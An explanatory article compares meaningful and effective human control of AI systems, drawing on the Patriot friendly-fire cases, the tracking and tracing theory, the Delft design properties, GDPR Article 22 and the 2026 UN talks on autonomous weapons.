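# Meaningful human control and effective human control of AI systems: how the two are related

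## Where the two terms come from

Meaningful human control and effective human control are two standards for judging people's role in operating an AI system. Meaningful human control (MHC) is enough control that the system's conduct responds to legal and moral reasons and people are responsible for it. Effective human control (EHC) is human involvement that improves the system's performance and lowers its risks. The term MHC comes from a campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The term EHC comes from a NATO research team, and two of the team's members compared it with MHC in 2019.

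An accident from the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how one can be present without the other. The US Army's Patriot air defence system detects incoming aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot; in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with the system to explain how a Patriot unit destroyed a US Navy F-18. After another unit shot down a British Tornado, commanders kept their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before anything fired. The radar then showed a false ballistic missile track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries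 under the battalion's command were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who in its view had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had engaged.

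The Tornado inquiry shows more clearly how little information a crew may have. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The symbol on their display indicated a radar-seeking missile coming straight at them. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They could have held their fire, and the system would probably then have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but they had almost no information to suggest that they should wait.

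MHC is mainly concerned with who answers for the outcome, and EHC with whether the person's involvement helped. In the F-18 case, the board held the tactical director responsible. Human involvement worked poorly there, because the launch came about through the standby arrangement, which commanders had added as a human check. The two questions are connected, since it is hard to blame someone fairly for not using a power that they had no good grounds for using.

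### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's place in an automated process relative to its control loop, the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system while it runs. An operator is in the loop if the system cannot take the critical step without them. An operator on the loop watches a system that proceeds by itself, and can intervene; Hawley also calls this supervisory control. When the operator is out of the loop, nobody guides the system or can stop it. The positions can be told apart by what happens if the operator does nothing. Patriot, for example, will not launch a missile without the operator's action in semi-automatic mode, but will in automatic mode.

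A finer scale, the levels of automation, underlies these labels. It runs from fully manual work to full autonomy as the machine takes over more of the observing, deciding and acting. A system can be at different levels for different functions. Patriot, for example, detects and classifies objects by itself in both modes, which differ only in whether the operator or the system decides to fire.

Whether a person is in or on the loop is a poor guide to the quality of their control. For roughly two decades, US air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody ever clearly defined this requirement, and that developers and users were content to treat it as met by little more than "a warm body" at the control station. This is nominal human control, in which a person is present but lacks the time, understanding or power to affect the outcome. Hawley concludes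 that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. He had warned the Army about this in 1992, so he has some interest in having been right. But the British inquiry's findings are consistent with his view, as are those of a US defence task force, quoted by MIT Technology Review, which found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software.

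### Article 36 and the word "meaningful"

The campaigners who brought MHC into use were objecting to this looseness. In March 2013 a British defence minister assured the House of Lords that weapon systems would always be under human control. But two years earlier his ministry had written in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensor data, without consulting higher human authority. It added that this would be legal, provided the system could be shown to assess the principles of the law of war properly.

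Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April by a British campaign group concerned with the harm that weapons cause, called on the government to commit itself to meaningful human control over individual attacks. Someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, the group pointed out, so a promise of "human control" with nothing further excludes very little. It listed three requirements, without claiming that the list was complete:

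- Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason why an object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
- A person must start the attack by a positive action.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

Accountability belongs to what the NATO paper later called meaningful human control (MHC). But information and action are practical requirements that even an engineer interested only in performance would have. The original notion therefore already had an operational side.

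Article 36's deeper reason was its view that the law depends on human moral judgement. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and no formula determines what counts as excessive. Article 36 held that applying the rule requires a moral judgement by a person who is free to break it, and that the law draws its force from people repeatedly choosing to comply. The ministry had instead treated proportionality as a hard problem for software. On Article 36's view, a machine that made the right choice every time would still not meet the law's requirements. The argument does not settle how much judgement the person must exercise or when, and most of the later disagreement is about those questions.

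That November the group took its case to delegates of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively cruel effects. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gave the standard example of nominal control, a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop but has no real control. The memorandum also considered sensor-fused munitions, which search a predefined area and strike the first object that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of a vehicle's engine. The commander cannot intervene after launch, but if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, the commander can be expected to know what else might be hit. This is prior control, exercised through limits set before the system runs, and it can give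 the commander more control than the button-presser has. Its weakness is that the heat signature of a school bus may also match the profile.

The phrase spread quickly and became less precise. At the same CCW meeting, Human Rights Watch (2013) asked for MHC over "targeting and kill decisions". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left unclear whether the control applied to a whole weapon system, some of its functions or a single strike. Article 36 (2016) later reduced the idea to two premises: force applied by a machine with no human control at all is widely considered unacceptable, and a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without awareness of what is going on, does not have enough control. The word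 "meaningful" therefore requires more control than that person has, without specifying how much more.

Governments have not yet set the threshold in law. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the CCW's review conference in November 2026 gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Article 36 helped to found, still wants a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

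### From weapons to cars and clinics

Outside the arms debate, the term "meaningful human control" owes much to the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology, who in 2018 gave it a general theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing. The chapter *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) at one point credits them with introducing the concept, but later credits Article 36, whose paper came out five years before their theory. The philosophers extended the concept beyond weapons. Their conditions concern the relation between a system's behaviour, human reasons and the people who understand the system, and this relation is not specific to weapons.

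Liu and Xu apply meaningful human control to automated driving, medical diagnosis and the courts, and treat it as a principle for AI in general. They argue that a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system's conclusion must be able to change it, and that the change must take effect. For automated cars, they propose that the developer should be liable for accidents caused by a flaw in the algorithm, and the user for accidents caused by failing to take over promptly.

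The tactical director's case raises a problem for that second rule. Hawley argues that past experience with automation does not support the idea that drivers can drop what they are doing and smoothly take control in an ambiguous situation. If he is right, the rule will sometimes blame a person who had no real chance of taking control successfully. If the developer could not have foreseen the failure either, the result is a responsibility gap, a harm caused by an AI system for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Closing such gaps is a major purpose of MHC. Unclear blame does not always mean there is a gap, however. In the Patriot case, Hawley's evidence indicates that the Army cut training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War despite the known risks, and its leaders can be held responsible for that.

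### NATO's second term

NATO's research organisation uses exploratory teams to scope a subject before committing to a larger programme. One such team, HFM-ET-178, under the panel for human factors and medicine, took on MHC of AI-based systems in general, not just weapons. Slides by its co-chair, van Diggelen (2019), *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control*, list participants from American, British, Dutch, German and Swedish research bodies. The slides present two familiar positions. One is that battle has become too fast for people, so AI must act alone, and the other is that all lethal autonomous weapons must be prohibited. The slides also describe a warship approached by small craft. Some are probably fishing boats and one is probably a fast attack craft, and the crew has little time and too much information. Neither position would help that crew much, because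 they need a workable way to divide the work with their machines.

In *An Exploration of Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Systems* (2019), Boardman and Butcher set out the team's proposal to use "appropriate human control" as the umbrella term. There are two separate sets of reasons for keeping people involved, and "meaningful" had come to stand for only one of them. The umbrella term therefore has two components. Meaningful human control (MHC) covers the moral reasons and the legal ones, which are compliance with the law of war and accountability for operations. Effective human control (EHC) covers improving performance and reducing risks and unwanted outcomes.

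The case for EHC rests on the idea of a human-machine team, in which person and machine share a task and each makes up for what the other lacks. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, contrast this with the older picture of a human supervising a high-performing machine in a well-defined setting. According to Liu and Xu, the 2019 argument was that people and machines working together towards a shared goal are more effective than either alone. This is an empirical claim, and the Patriot crews show that it does not always hold. The two authors also recognised that pursuing efficiency single-mindedly may erode MHC, and that demanding too much human input may cause delay, bias and error.

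Their working description of human control is roughly that people can make an informed choice, early enough to influence the AI system, so as to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not want, now or later. It includes neither responsibility nor law. Taken by itself, it fits EHC at least as well as MHC, but Liu and Xu present it as an account of MHC, and van Diggelen's slides appear to do the same.

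Some of the confusion starts in the 2019 paper, whose abstract describes MHC by the operational outcomes that the body assigns to EHC. The team probably began with MHC as its name for the whole subject, and kept that broad sense in the abstract after narrowing it in the body. A later author who cites the paper for "meaningful human control" may therefore mean either sense. The narrower sense is more useful because it allows one to ask whether a system has one kind of control without the other.

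"Effective control" is also an established test in the law of state responsibility for attributing conduct to a state. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports only if it had effective control of the operations in which those acts took place. This test concerns a government's control over other people and is unrelated to whether an operator improves a machine's performance.

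### Strategy and execution

In December 2025 Liu and Xu redefined how the two terms relate. In their chapter, MHC provides strategic guidance and EHC is its operational execution. MHC is the macro level, which places AI within ethical and legal frameworks, and EHC is the micro level, which covers the technical realisation of MHC's ideas. They attach this reading to Boardman and Butcher's diagram. The four elements (legal, moral, performance, risk) and the warning about neglecting either side come from the 2019 paper. Liu and Xu added the strategic and operational labels, the contrast of macro and micro, and the ranking that makes EHC the means of carrying out MHC. Boardman and Butcher had placed the two side by side under a common heading. The new labels do not establish that EHC is part of MHC, which would need a separate argument.

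The new labels also fit the history badly. Article 36 wanted MHC over individual attacks, a clearly operational form of control, and the reprimand in the F-18 case concerned a single engagement. But the decisions that did most to make the Patriot crews ineffective, on the use of automatic mode and the length of training, came from far above the control station. The 2019 distinction concerns the purpose of human control, and a force can fail at either purpose at any level of command.

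## What makes human control meaningful

If meaningful human control (MHC) is meant to keep people responsible for what a system does, a theory of it can start from what makes people responsible for anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took this approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They thought policymakers and engineers had largely accepted the principle but lacked a detailed theory of what it meant, and so could not tell which rules or designs would satisfy it. They looked for such a theory in the philosophical debate on free will, where "control" means whatever connects a person to an action closely enough to make praise or blame fair.

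### Guidance control

Incompatibilists hold that nobody can be responsible for an action that prior causes fully explain. Some conclude that people have a special power to escape such causes, and others conclude that nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists think that someone can be responsible for an action even if it has causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism because it allows people to remain responsible for decisions they delegate. If responsibility depended on a special power that only people have, handing a decision to a machine might be enough to remove responsibility for it, whatever the machine was like.

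This account of meaningful human control uses the compatibilist theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if they have guidance control over it. Guidance control depends on the mechanism, which is the process in the person that leads to the action. The mechanism must be responsive to reasons, meaning that when it operates, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it in a broad enough range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to go out. We excuse them because they recognise the reason but cannot act on it.

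The mechanism must also be the agent's own. People make it their own by believing, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly hold them responsible for those choices. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the coin toss as their method and cannot blame it afterwards. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the mechanism is not their own because someone else put it there.

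The other circumstances serve only to test the mechanism that actually operated, much as an engineer learns about a bridge by asking what it would do under a heavier load. The theory does not require that the person could have brought those circumstances about.

### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon acts through her own judgement, her staff and the machine. For her control to be meaningful, this whole mechanism has to respond to reasons as her own deliberation would.

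To explain what that involves, they borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer leaves the room during a tennis final. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster fills the time with last year's final between the same two players. The viewer returns, sees the favourite win the old match and concludes that the favourite is this year's champion. Play then resumes and the favourite does win, so the belief is true, but the viewer would have held it even if the favourite had lost. Nozick therefore argued that a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the fact, meaning that the belief would have been different if the fact had been different.

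Take P to be the statement that children are present at a target. A weapon's sensors track P if:

- were P false, the system would not indicate that children are present;
- were P true, it would.

Both lines concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good track record does not establish them. One image classifier successfully separated wolves from huskies, but it used the snow behind most of the wolves to do so, and would have labelled a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. Statistical systems can still meet the condition because it does not require certainty, but somebody has to decide how reliable they must be.

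The system must track human reasons as well as facts. If the figures at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, and this gave the commander a reason to change her plan, the system's behaviour would have to change accordingly. The reasons can be a designer's or a legislator's as well as the operator's. For an automated car, they include all the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, though probably not one driver's private interpretation of them. Two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular car meets it, because they disagree about which norms the car should follow.

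### The tracing condition

Ownership of the mechanism becomes the tracing condition. Philosophers use "tracing" for cases where a person lacked control at the moment of harm but was responsible for getting into that state. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely, but he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. If somebody had drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

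Tracing an outcome of an autonomous system back to a person can involve several people and machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. By default the pilot defers to it in a split-second emergency, but he can override it. He is supposed to check beforehand whether his equipment will let him do what he ought to do, or have others check it for him. If he could have done so and did not, a later collision may be traceable to him. It may instead be traceable to the designers if they misunderstood their own system and the pilot did everything expected of him. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible.

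The tracing condition is met if at least one person involved in designing or using the system

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

The same person has to satisfy both clauses. Because the wording is "in a position to," a manager who left the test reports unread on her desk still counts, so her negligence does not create a responsibility gap. She probably would not count if nobody had sent her the reports.

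### One car, changed one fact at a time

Some of the conditions can hold without others. Suppose a car drives itself around a town with a licensed driver behind the wheel. It obeys the traffic rules and brakes for pedestrians wherever they step out. The manufacturer's head of safety knows what the car cannot do, has restricted it to streets and weather it can handle, and accepts that she will have to answer for an accident. Tracking holds because the car responds to the relevant facts and to the reasons behind the traffic rules. Tracing holds through the head of safety.

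Suppose the pedestrian detector reacted to the painted stripes of a crossing instead of to people. As long as everyone used the crossings, the car would behave exactly as before, and it might go a whole year without hurting anyone. But it would not brake for a child who ran out between two parked cars. Tracking fails because the car does not respond to the relevant facts, and it fails from the day the engineers install the detector, before any accident. Tracing can still hold, provided that the head of safety has the means to discover the flaw.

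A car with a good detector can still fail the tracking condition if it prioritises its schedule over rules that require it to wait. Such a car detects an ambulance behind it but does not pull over. It detects what is on the street accurately, but its behaviour does not respond to the reasons that apply there. A fleet owner might have wanted this behaviour, in which case the car would be tracking the owner's reasons. It fails the condition only because the public authority's reasons are the relevant ones on the road.

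The next case restores the priorities and changes only what people know. The head of safety still understands the car's limits, but the company's lawyers have assured her that accidents are entirely the driver's responsibility. The driver accepts this responsibility, but the advertising has led him to believe the car can handle anything. The car drives as well as it did at the start. But nobody both understands it and expects to answer for it, so tracing fails, and an accident would leave a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern in an army. The programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon because they lack training.

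A course that taught the driver the car's limits would fix this without any change to the car, and so would correcting the lawyers' advice.

### Control without an operator

Both conditions would still hold if the original car had no driver, because the car would respond to the same facts and reasons and its behaviour would still trace back to the head of safety. A town could keep a less capable car under control by giving it separate lanes where it never meets pedestrians or cyclists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count such changes to the surroundings as a way of satisfying the tracking condition.

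In the weapons debate, this puts them at odds with Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, who hold the stricter view that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda argued that nobody needs to be involved at that stage if the commanders have followed NATO's targeting procedures, since they will then use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an outcome from a distance in space and time. But they do not accept that existing procedures are enough, because a formal duty to consider the relevant factors does not make a commander able to do so. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom they cite, lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous drone, including whether the drone can comply with the law in that particular battlespace, whether the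 enemy could tamper with its software, whether staff could deactivate it immediately and how well its operators are trained.

Under this account, the operator can therefore be absent, but the people who act earlier must do a great deal. In 2018 the two philosophers thought a weapon deciding by itself to attack in an unstructured environment would fail the tracking condition, because it could not follow the reasoning the law requires. They were judging the machines of the time and left open whether later ones could meet the condition.

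Article 36's demand for a person who is free to break the law would apply however good the machines became, because even a weapon that tracked every relevant reason would lack that freedom. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention the objection that letting a machine control life and death is wrong in principle, but their conditions of tracking and tracing address the worries that machines will commit more wrongs and that nobody will be responsible for those wrongs. They claim only that the conditions are necessary, so someone who objects in principle can agree with them and still deny that the conditions are enough.

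### Four properties for designers

Engineers can build "tracking" into a product only if they know what it consists of in that product. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues at Delft (2021), including van den Hoven, tried to make the concept usable by deriving four properties that a system should have. They illustrated the properties with two scenarios. One is a car that drives itself while the driver stays alert, ready to take over. The other is a hiring program that scores recorded video interviews by the applicant's facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Neither the applicant nor the employer learns how the program arrived at the score.

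An AI system should have an explicit moral domain and stay within it. Car makers already define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work. The Delft group adds the question of where the system ought to work. A hammer, for example, can serve as a weapon, but that is not an acceptable use. In the hiring case, the employer wants less discrimination and more applicants, while the applicants want a say in how they present themselves. The designers have to decide which of these reasons the program must respect and state their decision openly. They can enforce some boundaries technically, for instance by geofencing a vehicle to keep it within a mapped area. Moral boundaries will stay blurred, so people have to decide when the system may depart from them and whether a given use is acceptable at all.

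People and AI also need compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge. A car is dangerous when its driver believes the automation has control but the automation operates as if the driver does. In hiring, the employer and the applicant may understand "teamwork" differently, and the program will have derived a third meaning from the annual reviews of current staff.

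People must also have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. The group takes over a rule from Flemisch and colleagues, which one can write as

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

Nobody should have authority over a task they are unable to perform, or responsibility for a task they have no authority over. A car that alerts its driver at the last second breaks this rule, because the driver has full authority but almost no ability to respond. A hiring process also breaks it if a manager has the final say but merely signs off on the program's recommendations.

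The fourth property is an explicit link between what the AI does and the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. People should be aware of their responsibility when they make a morally important decision. For example, a car that recognises an accident ahead could pull over and remind its driver of the duty to help. Anyone investigating an outcome should also be able to find the decisions that led to it, which depends on logging decisions about design and use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this property may be stricter than the original tracing condition, which did not require an inspectable record. It is also hard to achieve where many people and devices contribute to one result.

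The group arrived at these properties by structured brainstorming across disciplines and did not test them on a working system. They claim only that a system that completely lacks any of the four is not under MHC; a system with all four may still fall short. Each property comes in degrees, and how much is enough has to be worked out case by case.

### The law on attacks

The law of war sets more specific requirements. As Anews summarises it, parties to a conflict must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The fullest treaty text on these duties is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

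Distinction requires these people to direct the attack only at combatants and military objectives, but an object's status can change. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes respect for the law of war, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while, then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. A weapon that matches the bus to a stored profile will not detect the change. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposed restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars.

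To apply the rule of proportionality, the attacker has to estimate the harm to civilians in advance. The estimate depends on where and when the weapon will strike, which the user of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely.

Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A commander cannot recall a weapon that is out of contact, and so must rely more on the earlier precautions, chiefly by controlling the area and duration of the attack in advance.

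Whether a court can hold someone liable depends on the branch of law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability, under which a person pays for harm without being at fault, requires only a fairly simple causal connection. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government can therefore ensure that somebody compensates the victims of an autonomous weapon. But a criminal charge against a commander who could not foresee or influence the weapon's conduct will be unfair and may well fail in court.

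### Meaningful involvement in data-protection law

"Meaningful" also has an official interpretation in European data-protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, national or EU law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

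Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. Human involvement counts only if the oversight is meaningful and more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

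In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the article's reach in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that the automated calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. If an employer relied as heavily on the interview scores in the Delft scenario, the scoring would probably count as an automated decision too.

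Data-protection law and the Delft account differ on when human involvement is needed. A lender could design a scoring system that tracked every relevant reason and whose decisions traced back to a well-informed executive, but under the GDPR its refusals would still be solely automated unless a person meaningfully reviewed each one. The GDPR's test of meaningful involvement also has a different function from MHC in the weapons debate, because passing it takes a decision outside Article 22 altogether, so the right to contest under that article no longer applies. The EU's AI Act uses another word, requiring that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively".

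### What governments agreed in 2026

On 5 September 2026, the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus, ending three years of work. The report contains elements of a possible instrument, but they are not law, and the group did not decide whether the instrument should be binding.

The elements centre on the phrase "human judgement and control", without the adjective "meaningful". According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted text affirms that both judgement and control are necessary for complying with international law, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Campaigners had noticed the omission. The programme that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published for the session lists a side event whose title refers to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

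Whether a weapon falls under the elements depends on what it can do. A provisional draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair said hours before the later version was adopted that its decisive words were "is capable of", so the purpose for which a state designed the weapon does not matter. He also distinguished attacks whose planners have themselves identified a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation, from attacks whose planners specify only a class of targets and let the system determine which members of it to engage. A system used in the second way remains within the description.

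The text became weaker before it was adopted. In August the ICRC had urged governments to keep the draft's four practical measures for exercising judgement and control, and its requirements that a system be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It argued that testing and adequate predictability were essential to making human control meaningful. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped all four qualities, and references to design, development and ethical considerations, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it is not neutral, but the cuts it lists are specific. They directly affect tracing, because a commander can hardly understand a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict or explain. Without the reference to ethics, the text covers only the legal part of what the 2019 NATO paper called MHC.

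Governments also disagree about when control must take place. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked them in 2025 whether people could exercise it indirectly, before the system selects a target. Türkiye answered on the last day, when it joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase. It added that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also accept control in advance, but only on two conditions that Türkiye's statement does not mention: the authorising person must understand the weapon, and the weapon must respond to the relevant reasons.

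The CCW's review conference considered the report from 16 to 20 November 2026. Under its new two-year mandate, the expert group is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, possibly a binding protocol to the convention. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and governments settled on "develop". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating such rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, Anews reports.

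### Is the term too ambiguous?

Scott Robbins, in *The Many Meanings of Meaningful Human Control* (2023), objects that people use the term as if its meaning were clear, though they mean different things by it. The views described above support his objection. Asaro wants an operator who decides on each attack, the Delft philosophers accept a well-informed designer, and the data-protection authorities want a reviewer who can overturn the result. A government that promises MHC could mean any of these.

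The best reply is that an ambiguous term can be made precise, and that one purpose may call for different arrangements in different settings. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, for example, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the concept so that designers can apply the Delft framework more easily.

The framework does not settle whether "relevant reasons" are the reasons of whoever deploys the system or the reasons that ought to count. Suppose that a commander knows her weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it in an unlawful attack because it gives her an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is under MHC, since it responds to her reasons, wrong as they are, and she is plainly culpable. But their definition refers to the moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and those include the reasons against attacking. The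 car that ignored the ambulance responded to the relevant reasons only if those are the deployer's.

The two philosophers can defend the verdict on the commander, because they regard MHC as necessary but not sufficient for good conduct. A deliberate crime leaves no responsibility gap. But guaranteeing MHC in this sense would not guarantee lawful attacks. Anyone who wants both MHC and lawful attacks has to specify that the system must track the law's reasons, whoever deploys it. With that requirement, Robbins's objection is much weaker against the Delft account, though it still applies to governments that use the phrase without defining it.

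### Do some readings ask for the wrong thing?

An interpretation of MHC can be clear but unhelpful. If it requires a person to approve every strike, it may do little for the people at risk. The Tornado crew died even though a human crew decided to fire. Mary Cummings, one of the critics whom Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite, asks in the title of a 2019 article whether the aim should instead be "meaningful human certification". Certification here means that people establish that a weapon performs well enough before it enters service. Where the operator has no time to think, rigorous testing could well prevent more deaths than a last-second approval.

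Other readings of meaningful human control are mistaken because they require only that there be someone to blame. An army can satisfy them by naming a responsible officer for each system, regardless of what that officer knows or can do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against scapegoating people in this way, and their rule on ability, authority and responsibility excludes it.

Both complaints are sound against the readings they target, but they mostly don't apply to tracking and tracing. The Delft account does not require last-second approval, and certification is one way of showing that a system tracks the relevant facts. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just someone to blame. Certification cannot fully replace this, because a commander may use an accurately certified weapon without having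 learned its limits or expecting to answer for exceeding them.

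## What makes human control effective

A system can meet the tracking and tracing conditions even if the person supervising it adds nothing to its results. Effective human control (EHC) concerns what that person adds, but the 2019 NATO definition does not specify what any improvement is measured against or how much the person must be able to change. People have therefore interpreted the definition in two ways.

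The performance reading requires human and machine together to achieve better results than either would alone, while the efficacy reading requires the human's actions to change what the system does. Liu and Xu use both. They take the claim about human-machine teams from the 2019 paper and add that human authority is effective only if human choices truly shape the system's final outcome. To secure that authority, they would let AI decide routine, low-risk matters by itself, require human supervision of its proposals where the risk is moderate, and leave the final decision to people where the risk is high.

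### Influence and improvement

Suppose a hospital pharmacist checks the doses that a program proposes and can change any of them. If she often replaces correct doses with wrong ones, she has a great deal of control on the efficacy reading, because her decisions determine what patients receive. She has none on the performance reading, because the program would do better without her.

A human and an AI system can also satisfy the performance reading when the human has no influence over the system. Suppose a post office has a program that reads typed addresses and a clerk who reads handwritten ones. Each is poor at the other's work, so together they sort more letters correctly than either could alone. But the clerk never sees the typed letters and cannot stop the program from sending one to the wrong town.

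Limiting a person's influence over a decision can improve the results. One example uses conformal prediction, a technique that makes a classifier give a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a design in which the machine decides alone if the set has only one answer, and a person decides if it has more. They report that for certain tasks, accuracy was higher when the person had to choose from within the set.

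The choice of reading therefore affects the design. An engineer who cares only about average results might remove the pharmacist's power to change doses, or limit it to cases where the program's recommendation is uncertain. A hospital that wants someone to be able to stop a dangerous dose has to let the pharmacist keep that power, and then find out how well she uses it.

### Noticing, judging and acting in time

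The pharmacist's influence is useful only if it reaches the doses that are wrong. She has to notice that something is amiss, judge correctly what the dose should be, and change the order before a nurse gives the drug. The share of the program's errors that she corrects, r, is the product of three probabilities:

r = P(notices) × P(judges rightly, having noticed) × P(acts in time, having judged rightly)

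Suppose that the program proposes 100 wrong doses. She notices something odd about 80 of them, works out the right dose for 60 of those 80, and gets the change through in time for 50 of those 60. Then

r = 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.83 ≈ 0.50.

She does reasonably well at every step, but half of the errors still reach a patient. The product cannot be larger than its smallest factor, so if she noticed only 20 of the 100 errors, 80 would remain uncorrected even with perfect judgement and unlimited time. In the original example, a faster ordering system that got all 60 of her corrections through would raise r from 0.50 to 0.60, but it would not help with the 20 errors she never noticed.

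Each probability applies only to the cases that passed the step before, so the calculation does not assume that the steps are independent. They usually aren't, since someone who notices a problem late also has less time to act. This makes r easy to overestimate. If the hospital tests her judgement by handing her orders and telling her that they contain mistakes, she doesn't have to notice for herself that something is wrong. Her score will be a poor guide to her performance on an ordinary shift, when nearly every order is fine.

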